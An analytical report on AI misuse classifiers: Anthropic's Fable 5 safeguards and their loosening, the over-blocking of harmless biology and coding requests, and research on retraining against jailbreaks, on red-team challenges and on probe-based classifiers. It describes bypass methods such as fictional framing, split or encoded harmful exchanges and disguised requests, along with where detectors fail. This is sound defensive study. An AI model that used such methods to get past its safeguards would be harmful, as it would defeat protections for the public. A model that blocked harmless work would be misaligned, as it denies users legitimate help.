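The lower threshold catches nine more harmful requests and blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones, or 9,999 for each additional catch. If every wrong block wastes two minutes of a user's time, users lose about 3,000 hours in total, or 333 hours per additional catch. This could be well justified if the nine requests would have led to attacks on hospitals, but it would not be if they would have produced information from a textbook.

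In general, the number of extra false positives for each extra catch is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta \text{FPR}}{\Delta \text{TPR}}$$

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, ΔFPR is the rise in the false-positive rate and ΔTPR is the rise in the detection rate. In the example both rates rise by 0.9 percentage points, so the result depends only on how rare harmful requests are.

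This helps to explain why a low threshold can make sense as a temporary measure. Suppose a bypass spreads online and the number of harmful requests rises to 10,000, with the same error rates. The lower threshold then catches 90 more of them, with 999 false positives for each extra catch, a tenth of the earlier figure. Once a repaired classifier stops the technique and attackers lose interest, the number of false positives per extra catch rises again.

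But a lower threshold may not stop the bypass. If the technique makes a dangerous request look like a homework question, the classifier may score it close to zero, far below any threshold the developer could use. The service would then have 90,000 more false positives and still no protection from the technique. The developer can check this in advance by scoring the reported prompts with the classifier.

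### Complaints about harmless requests

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure is a poor measure of how often they were wrong, because it includes correct blocks and counts sessions, which can contain many requests. The rate also varied widely between users. A biologist would have seen blocks often, while someone who used the model to edit letters might never have seen one.

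Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on the day after launch, even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. The same question soon got a normal answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

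People at Anthropic largely agreed with the critics. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management there, told Goldman that Anthropic knew the safeguards would block some benign requests but wanted to make the model available as soon as possible.

Anthropic may have lost business over the complaints. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This is one company's experience, and a routing company benefits when customers use several models. Still, it suggests that a developer can't keep temporary measures in place indefinitely, because a strict model's safeguards don't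 cover users who leave for a less guarded one.

### Loosening the biology classifier in August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, in effect suspending one subject so that it could release the model for everything else. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

Anthropic gave two reasons for being so strict in biology. First, its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Second, harmful work can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic worried that capable attackers would exploit this by presenting dangerous tasks as legitimate ones.

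Raising the threshold would have been the quickest way to reduce false positives, but it would also have let through more dangerous requests. Anthropic instead changed how the classifier sorts requests:

1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
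4. It checked that the new version still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people understand symptoms, interpret lab results and study biology, and it could give healthcare workers more support with clinical tasks. It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little.

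The announcement gives no false-negative rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser classifier misses more dangerous requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old version blocked 10,000 biology requests, 20 of them dangerous. An 85% reduction leaves 1,500 blocks, which could include all 20 dangerous requests or only 12. The published figure would be the same either way. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, which is plausible after several weeks of work on the rules and the data, but the 85% figure alone can't confirm it.

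Anthropic has also given two descriptions of what the figure measures. In August, it said the figure was the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it said the figure was the reduction in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be true if nearly all the earlier fallbacks came from such questions.

### Loosening the cyber classifier in September 2026

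Cybersecurity took longer. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, which also sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. The main change to the Fable line came on 1 September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5.

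Part of this reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for any flaw, including ones that other models would miss. It is still not allowed to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, whereas people who search compiled programs are more often attackers. The new rule is probably also easier for a classifier to apply, because detecting whether a request contains source code or a compiled program is easier than predicting how hard a flaw will be to find.

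The announcement calls the 60% figure a reduction in false positives, but many of the requests that now get through were ones Anthropic had meant to block under the old rules. The figure therefore does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Better evidence is Anthropic's report in the system card that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less purely defensive coding work than Fable 5. Fable 5.1 still blocked more than Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

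Anthropic published more about missed requests here than it had for biology. In its own test, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples across the prohibited and high-risk categories. That is reassuring about recognisable requests, but a score this high doesn't show how close the classifiers came to missing some of them, and it is only weak evidence of how they handle disguised requests.

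### Verified access for professionals

Looser classifiers do little to help people whose ordinary work falls into the high-risk category. A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, so a developer must know who is asking to serve only the tester. Anthropic runs two programmes for this purpose.

The Cyber Verification Program loosens cyber safeguards for approved users. According to Anthropic, applicants supply identity details, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls in place. On 6 October 2026, the programme added Mythos 5.1 to the Opus and Sonnet models it already covered and moved from one level of access to three, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Independent researchers can obtain only the Defense level, and users of the free plan can't join. An earlier version of the help page, Anthropic's *Real-time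 cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, said that ordinary applications could not unblock prohibited uses such as ransomware.

The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology, but it has grown slowly. At launch in June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks. By late August it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, but other researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only Opus models. A subject-wide block can therefore last much longer for professionals than for the public, even though professionals have the most to gain from the stronger model.

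Anthropic also lets customers benefit from the restricted model without using it directly. In August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Customers receive the scan results but have less freedom to direct the model towards an attack, because the tool is built for one task.

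Verification also burdens honest users. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a software engineer describes how Claude Code found a small security flaw in his own product, but the safeguards stopped it during the repair. He objects that the Cyber Verification Program takes several business days to respond, asks for an identity document, ends any exemption from data retention and may still reject the applicant. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

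If his account is accurate, the block was a false positive under Anthropic's own rules, which class repairing a known flaw as benign. It happened more than two months after the September update. He also complained about a block that Anthropic intends. He wanted to know whether published attack code could be adapted to attack his services, and that work counts as exploit development. Verified access is available for it, but he considered the conditions unreasonable.

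He also argued that the safeguards do not hinder criminals, who can use models without any. He is right that blocking Claude protected nobody when GLM 5.3 could handle the same flaw. The argument is weaker for attacks that only a model like Mythos could carry out, since criminals have no unguarded substitute for it until open-weight models catch up.

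## Retraining on a few examples of a bypass

While a temporary measure limits the damage, the developer can retrain the classifier to block the reported technique. A classifier normally learns from thousands of examples, but the developer may have only one report of a new bypass. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model write the missing examples, a step they called proliferation. In their tests, one example of each technique was enough to stop nearly all further attempts of the same kind. Later work broadly supports this but suggests that careless retraining can make a classifier block far too much.

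### The retraining procedure

The steps below combine the method of Peng and colleagues with the process that Ming and colleagues describe at Sangfor. Anthropic's June fix to Fable 5 may have followed different steps. Suppose a user gets the crossword assistant to reveal solutions by asking for them inside a made-up story.

1. Collect confirmed examples. Staff check that the story really produces solutions, and write down how the technique works and what does not count as an instance of it. Peng and colleagues started from as little as one example per technique. Sangfor's security team gathers at least 30.
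2. Generate variants. A language model summarises the technique and applies it to other clues and other puzzles. Peng and colleagues asked for 1,000 variants of each technique. Sangfor's system first extracts a set of rewriting rules from the examples, then applies them to plain requests that staff have already labelled, so each variant inherits a label.
3. Add harmless look-alikes. If every story in the training data ends with a demand for a solution, the classifier may learn to block stories. The developer therefore adds stories that ask for something permitted, along with ordinary traffic. About half of the 4,000 or so new examples in each Sangfor round are harmless.
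4. Fine-tune the classifier, which means training an existing model further on the new data. Peng and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones alone, a cheap method called a low-rank update. Sangfor instead retrains the whole model from its base version.
5. Set the threshold again. Retraining shifts the scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the old error rates. Peng and colleagues picked a new one that kept refusals of known harmless prompts at their previous level.
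6. Test on old and new data. The tests should include attempts left out of training, altered forms of the technique, earlier bypasses and harmless requests. If a Sangfor version scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. If it does better but still misses the release standard, a corrective training stage concentrates on the examples it gets wrong and penalises missed attacks more heavily than wrong blocks.
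7. Deploy the new version, and keep the old one in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

In a typical Sangfor round, writing the examples takes about five hours, checking them takes three, and training takes six. The company's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand.

### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng and colleagues were pessimistic about fixed defences because attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release. They asked how well a developer could recover after seeing an attack.

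Their benchmark covers six published bypass techniques. They ran each technique on 100 harmful requests to obtain training examples, and on 100 others to test whether the defence now blocked it. They used a further 100 to test the defence against an unseen variant of the technique, to imitate an attacker who changes approach after being blocked. They used Meta's Llama Guard 2 to screen requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

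They compared five defences, all of which could draw on the same model-written variants:

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the known form, much weaker on altered forms |
| Fine-tuned guard | The classifier trains on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Best on both forms, smallest rise in refusals |
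| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical model sorts numerical summaries of the prompts | Much weaker on altered forms |
| Guard with examples | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks beside each new request | Lost less on altered forms than text patterns did |
| Defensive suffix | The system adds a reminder about ethics to the user's request | Sometimes better on altered forms than on the known form |

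With one example of each technique, fine-tuning the guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the known forms and 93.6% on the altered ones. After cuts of that size, a technique that had worked in 500 of 1,000 attempts would work in 2 in its known form and 32 in its altered form. The text patterns also cut success on the known forms more than fifteenfold, but like a blocklist, they were much less effective against altered ones.

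Fine-tuning the guard made it refuse only slightly more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues measured these refusals on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT that also supplied the harmless training prompts. They acknowledge that the guard may have done well partly because it had adapted to WildChat. Ordinary chats also contain few requests that resemble a bypass, so the test probably understates the increase in refusals for people who, for instance, write fiction about crime.

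The guard also learned all the techniques at once, so the experiment can't show whether its protection against one technique would survive later rounds of retraining on others.

### Why more variants helped more than a stronger writer

Peng and colleagues then varied the number of variants and the model that wrote them, again with one observed example per technique. Averaged over known and altered forms, the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned guard fell from 12% with no variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 per technique, roughly a ninefold reduction. Switching from the weakest writing model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) reduced attack success by only about 40%, and attack success did not fall steadily across the models in between.

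The researchers gave the guard without variants just as much training data by repeating the observed example, so the improvement came from variety. A plausible explanation is that a guard trained on a thousand copies of one story about one clue can simply learn to recognise the clue. If the same kind of story surrounds a thousand different clues, the examples have the story in common instead.

A developer can therefore get good results from a model that is mediocre at writing variants, even though many of them will be faulty. Peng and colleagues publish a few failures, including a variant that should have asked how to build a weapon but instead asked for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Training on such mistakes could teach a guard to block harmless requests, and Sangfor has a language model check every label before training.

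The finding does not hold if the writing model is too weak for the task. Sangfor's system closed 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language that had little training data and that the writing models handled poorly. The company's staff took over after two failed attempts.

### How a fixed detector goes out of date

A repaired classifier becomes less useful as attackers move on to other techniques. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast this happens. They collected 3,900 bypass prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, then trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of bypass prompts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

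The figures come partly from a simulation. About 3,000 of the bypass prompts derive from 76 texts on a website where users shared bypasses and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten texts, favouring those with many votes or a fast-growing number of votes, and combined them with different harmful requests. The data therefore track which bypasses were popular at the time, and they contain far fewer than 3,900 distinct techniques.

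Piet and colleagues also studied only single-message, universal bypasses written by people. Detectors could become outdated at a different rate against machine-generated attacks, narrow bypasses or attacks spread over several messages.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label every new prompt would be too expensive, so Piet and colleagues let the detector label them. This is called self-training. If *f*ₜ is the detector in week *t*, *X*ₜ the prompts that arrive that week and *D*ₜ the training data so far, the next training set is

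$$D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{(x, f_t(x)) : x \in X_t\}$$

The researchers train the next detector on *D*ₜ₊₁ as if every label were correct. Only the first month needs human labels.

To compare detectors fairly, they set each threshold so that every detector wrongly flagged the same share of harmless prompts. The table gives the share of bypass prompts that each version then missed:

| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
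|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-training worked as well as perfect human labelling. Piet and colleagues attribute this to how slowly the bypasses changed. A new bypass usually resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to recognise it, and adding it to the training data helped the detector recognise the next one.

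The same mechanism can make errors worse. If the detector mislabels a new bypass as harmless, the next version trains on that label and learns to let the technique through.

Results from several experiments fit this worry. When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of bypass prompts at 1% false positives, and 3.3% if it was retrained monthly. A detector trained once on that week missed 2.0%, and one retrained on human labels missed 0.2%. In another test, which started from a full month of human labels, the detector was retrained only on the half of the data it was least sure about to save money, and this raised misses from 0.2% to 2.2%.

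Piet and colleagues ran each of these variations only once. In the main experiment, the result for the detector trained once had a margin of error of two percentage points, so it is unclear whether self-training was ever truly worse than doing nothing. The gap between self-training and human labels is much more convincing. A developer without a good initial set of human labels probably shouldn't rely on self-training alone.

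### Finding a bypass by its effect on the model

Self-training cannot recognise a technique that looks nothing like the earlier ones. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does to the model:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answers and picks out the harmful ones.
2. A language model separates the user's harmful request from the surrounding text, which may be a bypass.
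3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that surrounding text, each about a different type of harm, and gives the results to a model.
4. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the system reports the text as a universal bypass.

The third step removes many false alarms. A model sometimes answers a harmful request without any bypass, but text that gets the model to answer harmful requests on many unrelated subjects is probably a bypass.

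At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor found 95.9% of the bypass prompts that had obtained a harmful answer, which is worse than the self-trained detector did on familiar material. But on two families of machine-generated attacks that neither method had seen, the monitor found 79% and 51% of the successful attempts, while the detector found 14% and 10%.

The monitor acts only after the model has answered, so it can't protect against the first use of a bypass. By design, it also misses narrow bypasses, because they don't work on the substitute requests. It relies on the moderation tool in the first step, which may detect technical help with an attack less readily than violent or abusive text. Piet and colleagues suggest passing the findings to human analysts, who could add confirmed cases to the detector's training data.

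*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes another detector for unfamiliar bypasses, which requires no information about whether an attempt succeeded. It has not been compared directly with either method from Piet and colleagues, and the paper claims no advantage over them.

### What later systems show about over-blocking

Sangfor's figures give a better idea of what retraining does to harmless requests that resemble the threat. Ming and colleagues report detection and false positives separately for two of their six rounds. One taught the guard about role-play bypasses and the other about gambling advice, which the company's clients wanted blocked:

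| Training data for the new threat | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless blocked | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the March 2026 version) | 97.4% | 66.9% | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| All 4,000 new examples | 97.6% | 1.4% | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Only the hard examples | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Hard examples and some easy ones | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.9% | 1.5% |

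Before retraining, the guard caught nearly all the role-play attacks, but only because it also blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play. Retraining fixed the over-blocking, an encouraging sign that repairs don't have to increase false positives. However, the figures come from Sangfor and cover only its own test sets.

"Hard" examples are those that the deployed guard gets wrong or is unsure about. Training on them alone did worse than training on everything, because most belong to one class: harmless in the role-play round and harmful in the gambling round. Sangfor keeps all the hard examples and adds a quarter or half as many easy ones, with more from the class the guard already handles well. Training on the resulting 2,200 to 2,700 or so examples matched or beat training on the full set. Peng and colleagues were right that variety matters, but when thousands of examples are available,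 the mix seems to matter too.

The March version had a respectable F1 score of 84 on role-play, even though it blocked two-thirds of harmless requests. F1 can hide over-blocking if most of the test prompts are harmful.

AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues built in 2025, detects unusual prompts and trains on them immediately, one at a time. In their tests, it typically reached its best block rate on a new technique after two updates. One problem is that the updates contained only bypass prompts, with no harmless look-alikes. To check whether the updates had damaged the guard's performance, the researchers measured F1 on 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts in ordinary language. It was about 85% after low-rank updates and 80% after full fine-tuning, and they concluded that low-rank updates preserve more of the guard's earlier training.

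There is a less comfortable explanation for the 80%. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect, as is usual, a guard that blocks everything would score

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 640}{2 \times 640 + 314} \approx 80\%$$

The fully fine-tuned guard scored between 80.0% and 80.1% after training on each of ten techniques, and it blocked every bypass attempt in the tests. A guard that blocked nearly everything would get almost exactly these results. Yang and colleagues report no false-positive rate after the updates, so it is unclear whether this happened. The 85% score for low-rank updates is only five points above what indiscriminate blocking would achieve.

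### Keeping earlier protection

Yang and colleagues also trained one guard on all ten techniques in turn, and it blocked 100% of the test attempts for each. But they tested each technique right after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether the final version still blocked the first technique.

Sangfor's record is more informative because the company ran every version on six public safety tests, besides tracking earlier threats. After six rounds, the changes in F1 score ranged from a 0.2-point drop to a 3-point gain. One score fell four points after the gambling round and regained most of that in the next. Retraining on all retained data therefore seems to prevent lasting damage to average performance, at least over three months, although a new version can still allow individual requests that an earlier one blocked.

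But the training set grows with every round, which Piet and colleagues expect to become a problem over several years. Sangfor slows the growth by discarding 30–50% of each new batch. *COPA* (2026) instead trains a defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) on one attack variant at a time, mixing in stored examples of earlier variants, mostly those the model currently handles worst. It balances the stored examples across attack types so that no single type dominates.

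Some systems avoid retraining. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that writes general rules about the attacks it meets. In tests with four attack methods on a Gemini model, the rules from the first 20 attempts cut the success rate of later attempts to nearly zero. The later attempts used the same methods as the first 20, so this result is comparable to Peng and colleagues' results on known forms and provides little evidence about altered ones.

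### Noticing a new bypass

All these repairs depend on someone first noticing a bypass. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful bypass after it happens, but their benchmark does not test this ability.

Sangfor learns of new techniques from clients, its own testers, research papers and security forums. It also uses software to measure how much each conversation differs in meaning from the training data and to group the most unusual ones. Staff review any group of at least 30. This is a sensible way to find a new kind of misuse that many people are trying, but a careful attacker who uses a private bypass a few times would never produce a group that large.

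Automatic detection of unusual prompts flagged 95.5% of the bypass attempts in Yang and colleagues' own tests. But when Ming and colleagues tried the same system on two kinds of misinformation, it flagged nothing and the guard never adapted. The prompts were harmful but written in ordinary language, so their form didn't stand out. Ming and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but the explanation is convincing.

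Automation also gives attackers a way to tamper with the training data. Sangfor has a person confirm each threat, partly to make such tampering harder. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for public collections of bypasses at an interval the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly, selects some by popularity, and adds them to its reference material without human review. This saves labour, but someone who can make a mislabelled collection popular might be able to weaken the defence.

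### Attackers who respond to the update

Neither of the two main benchmarks includes an attacker who studies the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues prepared their altered forms in advance, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The 93.6% reduction on altered forms would therefore probably be smaller against a determined attacker, who adapts after each block. Peng and colleagues also warn that people who know how a developer retrains might design attacks to exploit the process.

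*DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard against an automated attacker that adapts to it. In each round, the attacker collects or invents new strategies and tries them on the current guard. The guard then trains on those attacks, and the attacker has to find other strategies. This is closer to real conditions than training on a fixed set of altered prompts, although a human attacker may think of strategies that the automated one never tries.

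Peng and colleagues think rapid retraining suits misuse that takes many exchanges with the model, because the developer may be able to intervene before the attacker has everything they need. It is much less suitable when a single answer can cause serious damage, because the developer learns of the technique only after someone has used it.

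## Redesigning the classifier system

New training examples help only if the classifier receives the information that separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Otherwise, the developer has to change what the classifier reads or add another check that reads something else. In 2025, Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers that read questions and answers separately with one that reads them together. OpenAI has been adding layers to its safeguards over much the same period.

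### Harm that only the pair reveals

Suppose someone tells the crossword assistant that their guesses for 4 down are "otter", "tiger" and "horse", and asks what it thinks. The reply "The first one" gives away the solution. The same reply would be harmless if the user had asked which of three puzzles was the easiest.

| | "The first one." | "Hard to say." |
|---|---|---|
| Question about three guesses for 4 down | Gives away the solution | Harmless |
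| Question about which puzzle is easiest | Harmless | Harmless |

An input classifier and an output classifier that work separately block a question *x* with an answer *a* if

$$s_{\text{in}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{in}} \quad \text{or} \quad s_{\text{out}}(a) \ge \tau_{\text{out}}$$

To stop the one harmful exchange, the two classifiers must block either the question with every answer (the top row) or the answer with every question (the left column), and either choice also blocks something harmless. Retraining changes the scores, but it can't isolate the top-left cell, because neither classifier receives both the question and the answer. A single classifier that scores them together, with a score *s*(*x*, *a*), can block that cell alone.

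A developer can check for this problem by giving an expert exactly the text that the classifier reads. If the expert can't tell the harmful case from the harmless one, more training examples are unlikely to help. If the expert can tell them apart, it makes sense to try retraining first because it takes less work than a redesign.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In automated tests that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025, adding separate input and output classifiers to a model cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary conversations, which Anthropic said was too small a change to be statistically significant, but the rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

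The researchers knew that having separate classifiers read the question and the answer left a gap. They trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code or would otherwise make the answer unreadable without the question. This only partly closes the gap, because the input classifier has to recognise these requests without seeing the answer.

People then attacked two versions. In the paid contest, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and found no universal bypass. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants cleared all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal bypass and another a borderline one.

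Real attackers can take longer than the week participants had, but the challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep using a weakness once they had found it.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal bypass as the goal, because a partial one would also reveal gaps. The results partly support him. All four successful participants got detailed answers to every question. Two of them did not meet Anthropic's definition of universal, but that would not matter to someone who only wanted the answers.

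### The finding that led to a restructuring

Cunningham and colleagues report that later tests found vulnerabilities to two kinds of attack. One splits harmful content into pieces that look harmless individually. The other disguises the answer, sometimes so that nobody could recognise the harm without seeing the question.

In its September 2025 account of work with government testers at CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic says it gave them early versions of the classifiers, models with and without safeguards, internal documents and live classifier scores, which is far more than an ordinary attacker would have. Anthropic responded to several of their findings with patches or better filters. But when they found a universal bypass that encoded harmful exchanges, the company decided to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards instead of patching the single exploit, because it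 wanted to deal with every attack that relied on the same weakness.

Anthropic did not say what the new structure was, but it probably included the design that Cunningham and colleagues published four months later. That design addresses this type of weakness, and the researchers thank both institutes for testing versions of the system.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that month that Anthropic and OpenAI had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work, and referred readers to the companies' own posts. The statement is good evidence that the collaboration took place, but it includes no independent measurement of how much the safeguards improved.

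Early access probably matters more for a redesign than for a narrow fix. A developer can add a classifier after release, but redesigning the whole system takes longer and requires new testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its September 2026 release, and so missed the period when Anthropic could still have changed the safeguards before launch.

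### Reading question and answer together

The replacement is an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and answer together after each batch of tokens the model writes. In the crossword example, it could let the question through and stop the reply. It also helps when an attacker has split up the harmful content, because the model often puts the pieces back together in its answer.

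Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with a 2025-style system that reads inputs and answers separately. Their exchange classifier was the kind they already used for inputs, built from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, except that it also read the answers. They gave it no special training.

Attackers made 695,000 attempts against the separate-reading system and found 13 high-risk bypasses (those that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions). Against the exchange classifier they found two in 226,000 attempts, less than half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. Only one such attack worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

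This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the classifier and the guarded model also changed. Haiku is a larger and more capable model than the old output classifier. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. Using the larger classifier on every answer made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run.

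### The cost of a two-stage cascade

Most traffic is harmless, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of it. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and the expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. If the two cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange, and the first stage passes on a share *p* of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *c*₂ set to 1,

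$$C = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

so the cascade costs 43% of what it would cost to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share given in the paper. Passing on half as much traffic would therefore save little (C would fall from 0.43 to 0.38). Most of the remaining savings have to come from a cheaper first stage.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this saving came from the cascade. A newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software had already cut the cost threefold. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat below the 2.3 the formula predicts. The published costs are approximate, and the formula leaves out any overhead from running two classifiers.

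A cascade can also lose some protection. It blocks an exchange only if the first stage flags it and the second stage agrees. If the first stage flags a share *d*₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second catches a share *d*₂ of those it receives, the system catches

$$d = d_1 \times d_2$$

In a two-stage system, a more accurate classifier checks only what a first classifier, which uses less compute, has flagged. An attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second. If the first stage hypothetically catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 93.1%. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 98%.

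The developer can reduce this risk by setting a low threshold for the first stage, where false positives use computing time but don't cause refusals. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of recorded attacks. This threshold protects well against similar attacks, but its protection against new techniques is much less certain.

### Probes on the model's internal activations

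The cheapest first stage reuses work that the guarded model has already done. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results:

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* and *b* are learned in training, and σ turns the raw score *z*ₜ into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in compute with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

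Like an output classifier, the probe has to score every token, although the label applies to the whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless small talk before only one turns to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the small talk.

The researchers made two changes. They averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't trigger a block, and they weighted each token's penalty by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

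$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score and *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 3. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so nearly all the training pressure falls on the third point. If the exchange is harmful, the probe can go on rating the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the probe pays heavily for the one high score, which is sensible because in use that score could have stopped the answer.

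The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used for training. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks and did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone. Their errors were less similar than those of two external classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

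Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can shape a model's text much more easily than its activations. That is plausible, but this test used recorded attacks, so it can't show whether attackers could adapt to the new defence.

Developers also have to train a new probe for each new model, because a probe's weights fit one model's activations. A company that protects someone else's model usually can't use probes, because it can't read that model's activations.

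### How well the combined system worked

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ puts a probe first and sends whatever it flags to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The deciding score is a weighted average:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe costs almost nothing and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the cost formula gives *C* ≈ 0.055. This is about an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier cascade, and agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. They give these results for the four systems:

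| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk bypasses found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the clearest result. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of extra computing when the system guards Opus 4.

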